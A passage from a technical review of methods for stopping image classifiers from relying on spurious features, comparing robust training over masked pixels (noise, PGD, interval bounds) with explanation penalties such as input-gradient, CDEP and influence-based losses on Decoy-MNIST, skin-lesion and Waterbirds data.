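where each entry of ε lies between −k and k, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the loss after the worst change to the masked pixels. The methods differ in how they estimate this maximum.

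*Avg-Ex* replaces it with an average:

1. Draw several patterns of random noise with mean zero and variance v.
2. Set each pattern to zero outside the mask and add it to the image.
3. Compute the loss on each noisy copy and take the mean.
4. Add α times this mean to the loss on the original image, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce the total.

Proposition 1 describes this method, apart from the missing loss on the original. The method is simple, and its only settings are v, α and the number of copies. More copies improve the estimate of the average but don't bring it any closer to the worst case.

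*PGD-Ex* searches for the worst change. The name comes from projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use to train networks against small malicious changes to images. The search works as follows:

1. Start from the image, usually with a random change within the range.
2. Compute how the loss would respond to a small increase in each masked pixel.
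3. Move every masked pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than k from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Heo and colleagues use seven rounds.

The network then trains on both the original image and the changed one. The search starts again each time the image comes up, because the worst change depends on the current parameters. The changed image is within the allowed range, so its loss can't exceed the true maximum over that range. But its loss can be lower, in which case the network doesn't train on a change that would do more harm.

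*IBP-Ex* approaches the maximum from above. It uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, developed into a practical training method. Instead of trying particular changes, it calculates a range that must contain the value of every unit in the network:

1. Give each masked pixel the interval from k below its value to k above it. Every other pixel keeps its exact value.
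2. Describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. In a layer that multiplies by weights W and adds b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. If the layer then applies a function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, apply it to both ends of the interval.
4. Continue to the last layer, which gives a lowest and a highest possible score for each class.
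5. Take the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for all the others, and compute the loss from this combination.

No change within the range can produce a higher loss than this. If the correct class still has the highest score in step 5, the network gives the right answer for every value of the masked pixels within the range. The calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice. When Heo and colleagues trained on the skin photographs, IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training and PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long.

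### Loose bounds

The guarantee can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one layer copies a masked pixel into two hidden units, and the next subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, whatever the pixel's value. But IBP treats the two units as if they could vary separately, so it gives each an interval of radius k and their difference a radius of 2k. Training would then penalise the network for depending on the pixel, even though it doesn't.

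Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, illustrate the consequence with a small network that classifies every point in a square correctly. The wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one, but the IBP bound allows it to score up to 0.6 above. They prove that, in untrained networks without ReLUs, the bounds become looser as layers get wider, and exponentially looser as the network gets deeper. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a ReLU also loosens the bounds when its input could be either positive or negative.

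Each additional masked pixel also widens the intervals, adding k times its absolute weight to the radius of every first-layer unit it feeds. The resulting radius is the exact worst case for a single linear layer, but later layers multiply any excess width. Heo and colleagues therefore recommend IBP-Ex only for small networks, with fewer than about four layers.

Training partly corrects the problem. Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt so that the bounds become much tighter, provided k starts at zero and grows slowly. Heo and colleagues followed this schedule and usually chose the largest final k at which training still converged. However, Mao and colleagues show that tight bounds severely restrict the weights a network can have, which lowers its ordinary accuracy. Even so, IBP is still at the core of all the leading methods for training networks with such guarantees, according to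 *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

### Why the search for the worst change gets harder

In a linear model, the sign of each weight shows which way to move each feature. This does not work in a deep network, because moving one pixel can switch hidden units on or off and so reverse the effect of moving another. If each of D masked pixels moves to one end of its range, there are 2^D possible changes, and the worst change may lie between the ends. Mao and colleagues note that finding it exactly is generally intractable.

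PGD avoids this by moving all the pixels at once, so the number of steps does not have to grow with D. However, it only moves uphill from where it starts, so it can end at a local maximum, where no small adjustment increases the loss but a very different change would. Gowal and colleagues ran PGD on a handwritten eight for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, and the network still classified the image correctly under the worst change PGD found. An exhaustive search found a change of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

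Mądry and colleagues report more reassuring evidence. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The local maxima were far apart but had very similar losses, so it hardly mattered which one the search found. They acknowledge that isolated, much worse changes could still exist, and the handwritten eight shows that they sometimes exist. Heo and colleagues saw little benefit from using more than seven steps, but this is weak evidence that the search had found the worst change, since a search stuck at a local maximum would also stop improving.

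Most of this research concerns changes too small for a person to notice. Removing a shortcut requires much larger ones, because the permitted changes must be large enough to turn one decoy into another or a patch into skin. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) found that PGD has more trouble escaping local maxima when the inputs and the permitted change are scaled up together. Heo and colleagues suggest that local maxima explain why PGD-Ex lost more accuracy than IBP-Ex when they replaced the skin patches with a plain colour.

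Large ranges also make the network harder to train. As training adjusts the parameters, the worst change to the input can jump from one pattern to a very different one, which abruptly changes the direction in which the parameters should move. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, show that these jumps can be larger when the range is wider. In their experiments, networks trained with large ranges had difficulty leaving their poor starting point, and some ended up giving the same answer for every input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports a similar failure when training starts from random parameters, and a significantly lower loss when it starts from a network already trained on a smaller range.

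A mask makes the task easier in one respect, because it leaves the core features intact. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues prove that a constant answer is optimal for a linear classifier when the range is large enough, but in their proof every input can change. When only the masked pixels can change, a model that uses the core features can do better than a constant answer however large k is. Training may still fail to reach that solution. The experiments with large ranges varied the size of the change rather than the number of pixels that could change, so they only indirectly support the claim about many masked inputs.

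## Penalising the model's explanations instead

An explanation penalty measures how strongly the output responds to the masked features and adds that response to the loss, so training reduces it directly. This avoids taking several passes through the network for every image, as training against the worst change does, or making many random draws, as training with noise does. Ross and colleagues see this direct approach as an advantage over methods that simulate changes to a feature, because someone has to write rules for those changes for each kind of data.

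### The loss of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez

The input gradient gives the output's rate of change for each input feature, so if making a pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, the gradient for that pixel is 2. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and so 784 of these numbers. Ross and colleagues use them in a loss with three terms:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

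Here ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mask Aₙ_d is 1 if feature d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary log loss. The second is the explanation penalty, the sum of the squared gradients with respect to the masked features. The third is weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters.

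The mask can differ from one example to the next, so it can mark a decoy square that appears in a random corner. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

They also found that penalising log probabilities worked better than penalising probabilities. A two-class example suggests why. Suppose the network computes the probability p of the first class by applying the logistic function to a score z, and z changes at rate g with some pixel. Then p changes at rate p(1 − p)g, while the sum of the two log probabilities changes at rate (1 − 2p)g. With p = 0.99 and g = 2, the first rate is about 0.02 and the second about −1.96. A penalty on the probability would therefore have almost no effect on a confident network, even if its score depended heavily on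 the pixel.

### One training step

A training step with the penalty goes as follows:

1. Run the network forwards on a batch of examples and compute the log loss.
2. Run backwards from the summed log probabilities to the inputs. This gives the gradient for every pixel at once.
3. Set the gradients outside the mask to zero, square the rest, add them up and multiply by λ.
4. Add the result to the log loss and the weight decay.
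5. Run backwards again, this time to find how the total changes with each parameter. This pass has to go through the calculations of step 2 as well as those of step 1.
6. Move each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the total.

Step 5 needs the gradient of a gradient. For example, in a network with one hidden unit, f = w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), the input gradient is w₁w₂ while the unit is active, and the penalty is λ(w₁w₂)². The penalty's derivative with respect to w₁ is 2λw₁w₂². Descending this gradient moves w₁ towards zero, which makes the network less sensitive to x.

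The number of masked features doesn't affect the amount of computation. Step 2 produces all 784 gradients whether the mask covers 16 pixels or 700, and the mask only determines which of them count in step 3. By contrast, LIME must run the network on many altered copies of an input to explain one prediction. Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds per explanation for LIME on Decoy-MNIST and 0.000045 seconds for gradients. At those speeds, explaining all 70,000 images once would take about 30 hours with LIME and three seconds with gradients. The timings come from a laptop and only indicate the scale.

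The second backward pass adds a fixed overhead. According to Rieger and colleagues, even the simplest gradient penalties more than double the memory needed for training, because the computer has to store every layer's gradients as well as its activations.

λ is harder to choose than the weight on an ordinary penalty. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. If those data contain the same shortcut, this method favours a λ that leaves the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the log loss and the penalty are of similar size early in training. In their test, a value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a much larger one made the network no more accurate than guessing.

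### Experiments with masks

On Decoy-MNIST, test accuracy was 55% without the penalty. With every decoy square masked, it was 96%, equal to the accuracy of the same network on plain digits.

In another test, each of 100 examples combined four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements from a breast cancer dataset, paired so that both indicated the same label. An ordinary network was right 92% of the time on average, but only 81% after Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they penalised the network's gradients with respect to those four features during training, removing the features barely changed its accuracy. They repeated this with 350 random divisions of the data, so the result is fairly reliable despite the small dataset.

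On the small coloured grids, where both the corners and the top row reveal the class, about 1,000 images with masks, or 5% of the data, were enough to switch the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule. When every training batch included some of these images, 50 were enough. Across a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of the two rules, so a penalty that is too weak may reduce a shortcut without removing it.

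Masks can also reduce the number of training examples needed. With a penalty on everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Penalising only the corners lowered accuracy on small datasets. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

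### Finding other rules without masks

Where nobody knows which features are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues propose generating several models that use different features. Their method, find-another-explanation, works like this:

1. Train a network without any mask.
2. For each training example, mark the features whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one. This usually selects 2% to 5% of them.
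3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the features that the new network relies on most to the mask, and repeat.
5. Stop when accuracy drops or the explanations no longer change.

An expert then examines the networks and chooses the one with the most sensible rule. On the coloured grids, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, as expected when only two rules exist. On Decoy-MNIST, a single repetition recovered the accuracy on plain digits, although some of the last networks used the squares again. On the combined flower and cancer data, later networks did worse on the training data but better on the test data.

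The method was less convincing on messages from two internet discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The most important words changed between networks but mostly remained plausible, and test accuracy was unstable. Even an expert might therefore struggle to say which network had learned the intended rule. The method also depends on a network using the shortcut strongly enough for the shortcut's features to pass the 67% threshold.

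### The link to random noise

In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that adding a small amount of noise to the inputs during training is approximately the same as penalising the gradient. *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* cites this as a precedent and derives the penalties that correspond to randomly deleting features. Bishop's argument also applies when only the masked features receive noise.

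Suppose the loss is the squared error (f(x) − y)², and training adds independent noise ε_d, with mean zero and variance v, to each masked feature. Write g_d for the gradient of f with respect to feature d and h_d for its second derivative, or curvature. For small noise,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Σ g_d ε_d + ½ Σ Σ h_de ε_d ε_e

where h_de is the mixed second derivative and h_dd = h_d. Now put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ε_d average to zero, and so do products of two different ones. Each ε_d² averages to v. To first order in v, this leaves

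(f(x) − y)² + v Σ g_d² + v (f(x) − y) Σ h_d

The middle term is the explanation penalty with λ = v. The last term, which involves curvature, depends on the error f(x) − y. Under squared error, the best prediction for an input is the average label for that input, so when the model fits well, its errors there average out to roughly zero and the curvature term becomes small. A linear model has no curvature, so the formula is exact for noise of any size.

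The penalty thus replaces an average over random draws with a formula. With normally distributed noise, a single draw estimates the middle term of the expansion with a standard deviation of 1.4 times the correct value. Reducing that to 10% takes 200 draws, whether ten features are masked or ten thousand, so sampling this noise never required exponentially many draws. The formula reduces the computation by a large constant factor at most, and by less in practice, because errors in the estimates partly cancel over many images and training steps.

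For classifiers, the equivalence is looser than the calculation for squared error suggests. Differentiating the log loss twice for two classes shows that noise adds a penalty of ½v × p(1 − p) × Σ g_d², apart from a curvature term, where g_d is now the gradient of the score. The penalty of Ross and colleagues is λ(1 − 2p)² × Σ g_d². The two depend on the network's confidence in opposite ways:

| Probability p | Factor for noise, p(1 − p) | Factor for the explanation penalty, (1 − 2p)² |
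|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Noise has the most effect on examples where the network is undecided, and the explanation penalty has the most effect where the network is confident. Networks that have found a shortcut are usually confident on nearly all the training data, so the penalty would act at almost full strength and small noise would do little to correct them.

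### Whether the penalty escapes the cost of many features

Each training step takes the same amount of compute however many features the mask covers, but λ may need to grow with the number of features, for the same reason the noise does in Proposition 1. The calculations that follow are not from a published paper.

Take the same regression problem, with D irrelevant features that all equal the label y and one core feature with an error of variance 1/K. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to a feature is its weight. If the irrelevant features have total weight S, the penalty is smallest when each of them has weight S/D, and it is then λ × D × (S/D)² = λS²/D. Adding the average squared error gives

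(1 − S)²/K + λS²/D

which is lowest at

S = (D/λ) / (D/λ + K)

This is the formula for additive noise with λ in place of v, and the penalty is diluted in the same way. Splitting a weight equally among a hundred copies divides the penalty by a hundred, so the model can keep using the shortcut with little penalty. *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* makes the underlying point for two almost identical features, that a penalty on squared weights is lowest when both have equal weight. The paper describes this as good for robustness, which is true when both features are relevant and either may fail.

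Noise with a variance of 90 would take a pixel far outside its range, but λ is only a number in the loss, so setting it to 90 doesn't change the image or require additional samples. A developer can therefore compensate for the dilution by raising λ in proportion to D, as long as training still works.

The recommended way of choosing λ, matching the penalty to the log loss, gives a smaller λ when the mask covers more of the image. This is because the weights are random at the start of training, and each additional masked pixel increases the penalty. But overcoming the dilution requires a larger λ.

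A penalty on absolute gradients would remove the problem. The sum of the absolute weights is S however many features share it, so the total becomes

(1 − S)²/K + λS

and the best S is 1 − λK/2, or zero if λ is at least 2/K. The number of features no longer appears. The table uses K = 10.

| Irrelevant features | Total irrelevant weight with a squared penalty, λ = 1,000 | λ for 10%, squared penalty | λ for 10%, absolute penalty |
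|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 900,000 | 0.18 |

This resembles the worst-case change in a linear model, which also depends on the sum of absolute weights. Ross and colleagues mention penalising absolute gradients as future work, to make the gradients sparse. Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), includes this penalty among several possible extensions. Because the absolute value has a kink at zero, gradient descent tends to jump back and forth across zero instead of settling there.

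The squared penalty compares better with randomisation when the irrelevant features vary separately. Suppose a network outputs the product s₁ × s₂ of two irrelevant features with values −1 and +1. Neither feature is correlated with the output on its own, but the gradient with respect to s₁ is s₂, which is never zero, so the penalty detects the dependence at every training example. Because the penalty works directly on the original images, it doesn't need exponentially many edited copies to contradict a rule such as "if all ten features agree, follow them". However, it only constrains the network's response to small changes around the training examples, not to the larger change from a patch to bare skin.

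### Penalising the contribution of a whole region

Rieger and colleagues replaced the input gradient with another kind of explanation, contextual decomposition, and called the resulting method CDEP. It splits the network's score into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

Here β is the contribution of a chosen group of features, such as the pixels of a skin patch, and γ is everything else. The method calculates both parts in a single forward pass by splitting the output of every layer. In a layer that multiplies by weights, the weights apply to each part separately. A ReLU mixes the two parts, so the method needs a convention for dividing its output. The loss then adds λ times the absolute difference between β, converted to a probability scale, and a target that the user sets.

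CDEP doesn't need to compute the gradient of a gradient, and it uses only slightly more memory than ordinary training. It can also reduce computation when the early layers of a network are frozen, as in the skin experiment, because training only has to backpropagate through the last few layers.

In the linear example, CDEP would also avoid the dilution, because the whole group contributes the sum of its weights times y, or Sy, however many features share the weight. But positive and negative contributions can cancel. If a network adds one masked pixel and subtracts another of equal brightness, their joint contribution is zero, even though the output would change if only one of them did. A penalty on each gradient would still penalise the network's use of both pixels.

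Rieger and colleagues compared CDEP with the squared-gradient penalty and a penalty on expected gradients, which average the gradient over points between the input and other examples. The first two rows show test accuracy in percent, averaged over 30 runs. The last row shows the AUC, multiplied by 100, on skin photographs without patches.

| Test | Ordinary | Squared gradients | Expected gradients | CDEP |
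|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Coloured digits, colours inverted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 31.0 |
| Skin photographs without patches | 87 | 75 | not tested | 89 |

All three penalties removed the shortcut on Decoy-MNIST. On the skin photographs, the gradient penalty did considerable harm, and Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients does not help with complex features. Their evidence is weak, because memory limits forced them to train with only 16 photographs at a time and a low learning rate, and they could not try many other settings. CDEP improved on ordinary training by only 0.02 on the usual scale, but the patches had done little damage to that network.

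The coloured digits are a harder case for a mask, because the colour is in the same pixels as the digit. Rieger and colleagues penalised the contribution of single pixels, which can carry colour but not shape, and did not penalise groups of pixels. This gave 31% accuracy, which is well above the 10% expected from guessing but far from a solution. They point out that converting the images to a single colour channel would remove the problem entirely. When such a simple edit is available, it is clearly the better remedy.

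CDEP also helped with text. Rieger and colleagues added words to film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that revealed whether a review was positive or negative, then tested on reviews where the words no longer did so.

| Planted words | Ordinary training | CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" or "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" or "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "he" or "she" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

Rieger and colleagues did not test swapping the words at random during training, though it would have been easy. It is therefore unclear whether CDEP was the better remedy in this experiment.

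Setting a target for the model's explanations can also make a feature more important, which redrawing the feature at random cannot do. Rieger and colleagues tried this on data about criminal defendants, where the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. An ordinary network wrongly recommended prison for 47% of black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 22% of white defendants. Hiding race from the network left most of this disparity, with rates of 44% and 23%, because other features, such as age, also differ between the groups. Training the network to use race together with those features reduced the rates to 39% and 20%, while accuracy stayed about the same.

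### Using the influence of training examples

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, argue that an input gradient describes a trained model but not how training produced it. They use influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a model's parameters would change if a training example changed slightly. The full calculation involves the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of parameters, which is impractically large for most networks. They replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves the rate at which changing an input feature would alter the direction of the next training step.

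For each masked feature, their method multiplies this influence by the input gradient and penalises the square of the product. The penalty is therefore large for a feature that strongly affects both the output and learning. On Decoy-MNIST, the network recovered in fewer passes through the data than with the gradient penalty, but each pass took longer, so the total time was nine minutes compared with seven for the gradient penalty.

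They tested both penalties on two sets of photographs. One shows horses and dogs, and a network can recognise many of the horses by a text label in the corner. The other consists of ordinary colour photographs of the sugar beet leaves. In one test they randomised the irrelevant region and kept the rest, and in the other they did the reverse. A network that ignores the irrelevant region should score well on the first test and close to 50% on the second.

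| Photographs | What the test keeps | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs | relevant region | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs | irrelevant region | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves | relevant region | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves | irrelevant region | 70% | 54% | 51% |

The influence penalty did better on the leaves. The network's accuracy was close to chance from the background alone and 62% from the leaf alone, which is low but higher than with either alternative. The horse photographs do not support the same conclusion. With the influence penalty, the network was 76% accurate when only the irrelevant region remained, slightly more than without any penalty. Shao and colleagues stress that it was more accurate, at 84%, when only the relevant region remained, but the gradient penalty did more to reduce what the network could learn from the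 text label.

The published formula marks irrelevant features with 1 and features the user wants to encourage with −1, but then squares the whole term, so both marks have the same effect. Either the experiments used a different formula, or they penalised relevant pixels too.

### Bounding boxes

Drawing an exact outline around every object takes a lot of time. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used rectangular boxes instead and compared several kinds of explanation and loss on two large collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO.

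Their own proposal, the energy loss, starts from a map A that assigns part of the prediction to each pixel. One such map multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. With A⁺ for the positive values and M equal to 1 inside the box and 0 outside, the loss is

−Σ M A⁺ / Σ A⁺

The loss is minus the share of the positive evidence that lies inside the box around the object, so a network can concentrate on a small part of the box without a penalty. Some earlier losses push the network to use the whole box evenly, including the background in its corners.

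The energy loss adds up the evidence without squaring it, so it should not suffer from dilution. In the linear example, when the label is positive and the core feature is close to the label, the share of evidence outside the box is about S. The loss then grows with S regardless of D, as a penalty on absolute gradients does. Rao and colleagues also tested a squared penalty like the one used by Ross and colleagues, and the energy loss gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the share of evidence inside the box. However, this comparison favours the energy loss because that loss optimises the same share that the test measures.

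With the energy loss, making the boxes less precise by enlarging them by up to 50% during training barely changed the results. Using boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs) raised the share of evidence inside the objects' boxes by up to 23 percentage points and lowered F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by 0.3 points. Applying the loss to a middle layer of the network instead of the input made training 1.7 times as fast and produced similar maps.

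Waterbirds-100 is a better test of shortcuts. It is a version of the bird data in which every training image has a background that matches the bird. Two of the four groups are therefore empty, so group DRO and reweighting cannot help. Rao and colleagues drew boxes on 1% of the training images and also tried the reverse task, classifying the background while ignoring the bird.

| Training | Birds, worst group | Birds, all images | Backgrounds, worst group | Backgrounds, all images |
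|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Even use of the box | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |

The same images and boxes improved both tasks, so the loss directs the network to whichever region the user chooses. This is a useful gain from so few boxes, but 56.1% on waterbirds over land is only a little better than guessing, so the network must still depend heavily on the background.

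Rao and colleagues found that training networks to focus their explanations on the object in ordinary photographs usually reduced accuracy somewhat, though a few networks improved in both accuracy and focus. The test photographs contain the same correlations as the training data, so a network that ignores them loses useful information, as it does when spurious features are randomised.

### Penalties and counterexamples

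CAIPI and the explanation penalties both rely on marking the parts of an input that should not matter. CAIPI uses the marks to create new training examples, called counterexamples, while a penalty uses them to add a term to the loss. Models trained with the two methods were almost equally accurate on the clothing version of Decoy-MNIST. However, using five counterexamples per image makes the training set six times as large, while the penalty adds one backward pass to each training step.

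*A typology for exploring the mitigation of shortcut behaviour* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) describes such methods using a common set of modules and compares several of them, including CAIPI's counterexamples, on shared benchmarks. All of the methods corrected a model, but the results differed markedly between tasks.

In the Waterbirds experiments of Chang and colleagues, the best edits did much better than the gradient penalty. An edit can show the network a waterbird without any water, while a penalty only makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the water.

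## Where explanation penalties fail and what robust training adds

The main objection to a gradient penalty is that it only measures the network's response at the training examples. A gradient of zero means a very small change in a feature has no effect on the output, but a larger change can still have a big effect.

Two hidden units are enough for this to happen. Let s be the strength of a skin patch, from 0 (no patch) to 1 (a full patch), and suppose part of a network computes

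f(s) = 2 × ReLU(s − 0.25) − 2 × ReLU(s − 0.75)

The output is 0 until s reaches 0.25, rises steadily to 1 at s = 0.75 and then stays there. If every training photograph has either no patch or a full one, the gradient is zero for all of them, and so is the penalty. But adding a full patch still moves the output from 0 to 1.

Heo and colleagues found the same problem in a trained network. They trained a small network on toy data, points on a plane where only the horizontal position should determine the class, and penalised the vertical gradient. The boundary between the classes was almost vertical at every training point, as the penalty requires, but it curved in between, so moving a point straight up or down could change its predicted class. With strong weight decay, the boundary became nearly vertical everywhere. Robust training with interval bounds (IBP-Ex) achieved this without weight decay.

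Robust training has the same weakness if its range is too small. In the patch example, changing s by up to 0.2 from either 0 or 1 leaves the output constant, so even the worst change adds no loss and the network keeps its shortcut. The range has to include inputs where the output changes.

### What the two theorems claim

Heo and colleagues support the toy example with two theorems about Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Fitting one to data produces a smooth curve, and a setting called the length scale determines how far an input must move before the output can change much. Their model has one core feature and one irrelevant feature, whose length scales come from the same distribution. Here r denotes the average of 1/(length scale)², so a small r means very smooth functions.

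Theorem 1 shows that even if the gradient penalty gives the fitted function zero slope in the irrelevant direction at every training point, moving the irrelevant feature by δ still changes the output. The change is at least an amount that is proportional to r × δ and also depends on the point's location. The only way to make this lower bound small is to reduce r, which also makes the function smoother in the core feature.

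The proof has several gaps. One step assumes that the point is much further than δ from every training point. Another multiplies inequalities by weights that may be negative, which would reverse them. The proof also ignores that these weights depend on the length scale when it averages over length scales. No positive minimum can hold for all data, because if every label is zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere. The theorem is therefore better read as an argument about how the change grows with r than as a guarantee.

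Theorem 2 concerns robust training. Call an input "covered" if the loss there is below some small threshold, and let C be the largest distance, in the irrelevant direction, from any possible input to the nearest covered one. The theorem states that the output changes by at most

2 × C × r × δ_max × f_max

where δ_max is the largest possible move and f_max the largest output. Robust training can reduce this limit by covering more inputs, which lowers C and leaves r alone. If it covers every input, the limit is zero. This is slightly too strong, because the outputs at two covered inputs may still differ a little, and the proof omits that difference. More importantly, C measures how well robust training has worked, so the theorem assumes much of the success that it seems to explain.

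An appendix gives a similar argument for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. If the masked gradients are zero at the training points, the remaining change in output can grow with the sum of the squared weights. The derivation gives only an upper limit, but it suggests why weight decay helps, since weight decay penalises the same sum.

### Why smoothing also weakens core features

A short calculation, not taken from a published paper, shows how smoothing closes the gap and how much it must restrict the function. If a function's curvature never exceeds M and the function is flat at two points a distance d apart, its values there can differ by at most Md²/4. For a patch whose strength goes from 0 to 1, guaranteeing an effect of at most 0.1 therefore requires M to be at most 0.4.

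Suppose the same limit applies to a core feature, such as lesion size, and that medium lesions are malignant while lesions 0.5 smaller or larger are benign. The output for a medium lesion can then be at most 0.05 higher than the average output for the two benign ones. A limit on curvature would still allow a straight-line response to the core feature, but weight decay shrinks that response too.

Ideally, a developer would smooth only the irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues argue that deep networks offer no practical way to do this. The first layer has separate weights for each pixel, but a pixel that shows a patch in one photograph may show the lesion in another.

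The penalty can also smooth the model without any weight decay, because reducing all gradients is one way to reduce the masked ones. This seems to have happened with the skin photographs used by Ghitu and colleagues. They calculated an upper limit on how much the gradients could vary when features change within a small range. Compared with ordinary training, the gradient penalty reduced this limit more than 200-fold for both the patch and the rest of the image. Average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%, although worst-group accuracy rose from 51.7% to 63.0%.

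They also varied the weight decay. On Decoy-MNIST, the gradient penalty's worst-group accuracy fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its tuned value, but hardly changed with the share of images that had masks. Weight decay may therefore account for much of the success that earlier papers attributed to the penalty.

### The comparison on four datasets

Heo and colleagues compared nine ways of training, including average noise (Avg-Ex), a search for the worst change (PGD-Ex) and interval bounds (IBP-Ex). They also combined each of the last two with the gradient penalty by adding both terms to the loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent and averaged over three runs. For Salient ImageNet, it instead gives relative core sensitivity followed by accuracy.

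| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plants | ISIC | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 / 15.1 | 54.8 / 71.3 | 55.9 / 77.3 | 47.9 / 96.4 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 / 64.1 | 58.0 / 74.2 | 58.5 / 66.6 | not tested |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 / 72.5 | 68.2 / 72.4 | 60.2 / 76.4 | 52.5 / 88.3 |
| CDEP | 10.0 / 14.5 | 54.2 / 67.9 | 60.9 / 73.4 | not tested |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5 / 29.5 | 64.5 / 76.3 | 55.2 / 77.1 | not tested |
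| PGD-Ex | 51.4 / 67.6 | 78.5 / 79.8 | 64.4 / 78.7 | 58.7 / 93.8 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 / 68.1 | 73.8 / 76.6 | 64.2 / 75.1 | not tested |
| PGD-Ex and penalty | 95.8 / 96.9 | 76.7 / 79.4 | 67.5 / 79.6 | 65.0 / 94.6 |
| IBP-Ex and penalty | 95.0 / 96.9 | 80.1 / 81.7 | 65.2 / 78.4 | not tested |

Robust training did better than the gradient penalty in the worst group on all three datasets with groups, though only slightly on Decoy-MNIST. Average noise didn't improve results on ISIC, improved them slightly on Decoy-MNIST, and gave a useful improvement on the plants. Heo and colleagues suggest that the spurious signals in the plant backgrounds are unstable and disappear with slight noise.

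On Salient ImageNet, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy by eight points and raised core sensitivity modestly. Combining PGD-Ex with the penalty raised core sensitivity much more and lowered accuracy by less than two points. This fits the claim that the penalty alone also suppresses core features.

For each method, Heo and colleagues chose the settings that did best on held-out data. They tried four gradient penalty strengths, each with four amounts of weight decay. They also tried five noise levels, and ranges from 0.03 to 5 for PGD-Ex. They chose the learning rate that worked best for ordinary training and kept it for the other methods. On Decoy-MNIST, the held-out images had wrong decoys, like the test images, which makes good settings much easier to find.

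Some of the results for single methods are uncertain. In a separate list of settings for Decoy-MNIST, one PGD-Ex network has a worst-group accuracy of 58.6%, higher than the 51.4% in the main comparison, though its results varied a lot between runs. The gradient penalty's best worst-group accuracy is 36.2% in that list but 46.2% in the main comparison. The higher figure may come from different weight decay, which the list does not give. One row for the gradient penalty also matches the group DRO result exactly, including the standard deviations, so one of the two may be a copying error. None of these discrepancies would change the conclusion that the combinations did far better on this dataset.

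CDEP did no better than ordinary training on Decoy-MNIST and the plants, although Rieger and colleagues had reported good results with it. Heo and colleagues attribute the difference on the skin photographs to their network, which had no earlier training on everyday photographs, and to the different accuracy measures. The decoys were also much larger on Decoy-MNIST.

### Why the combination works on Decoy-MNIST

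To explain the combined result, Heo and colleagues measured the input gradients of two of the networks. For each training image, they calculated the size of the gradient over the decoy half and its ratio to the size over the digit half. The table shows the medians. The last column is an estimate, calculated by dividing the first median by the second.

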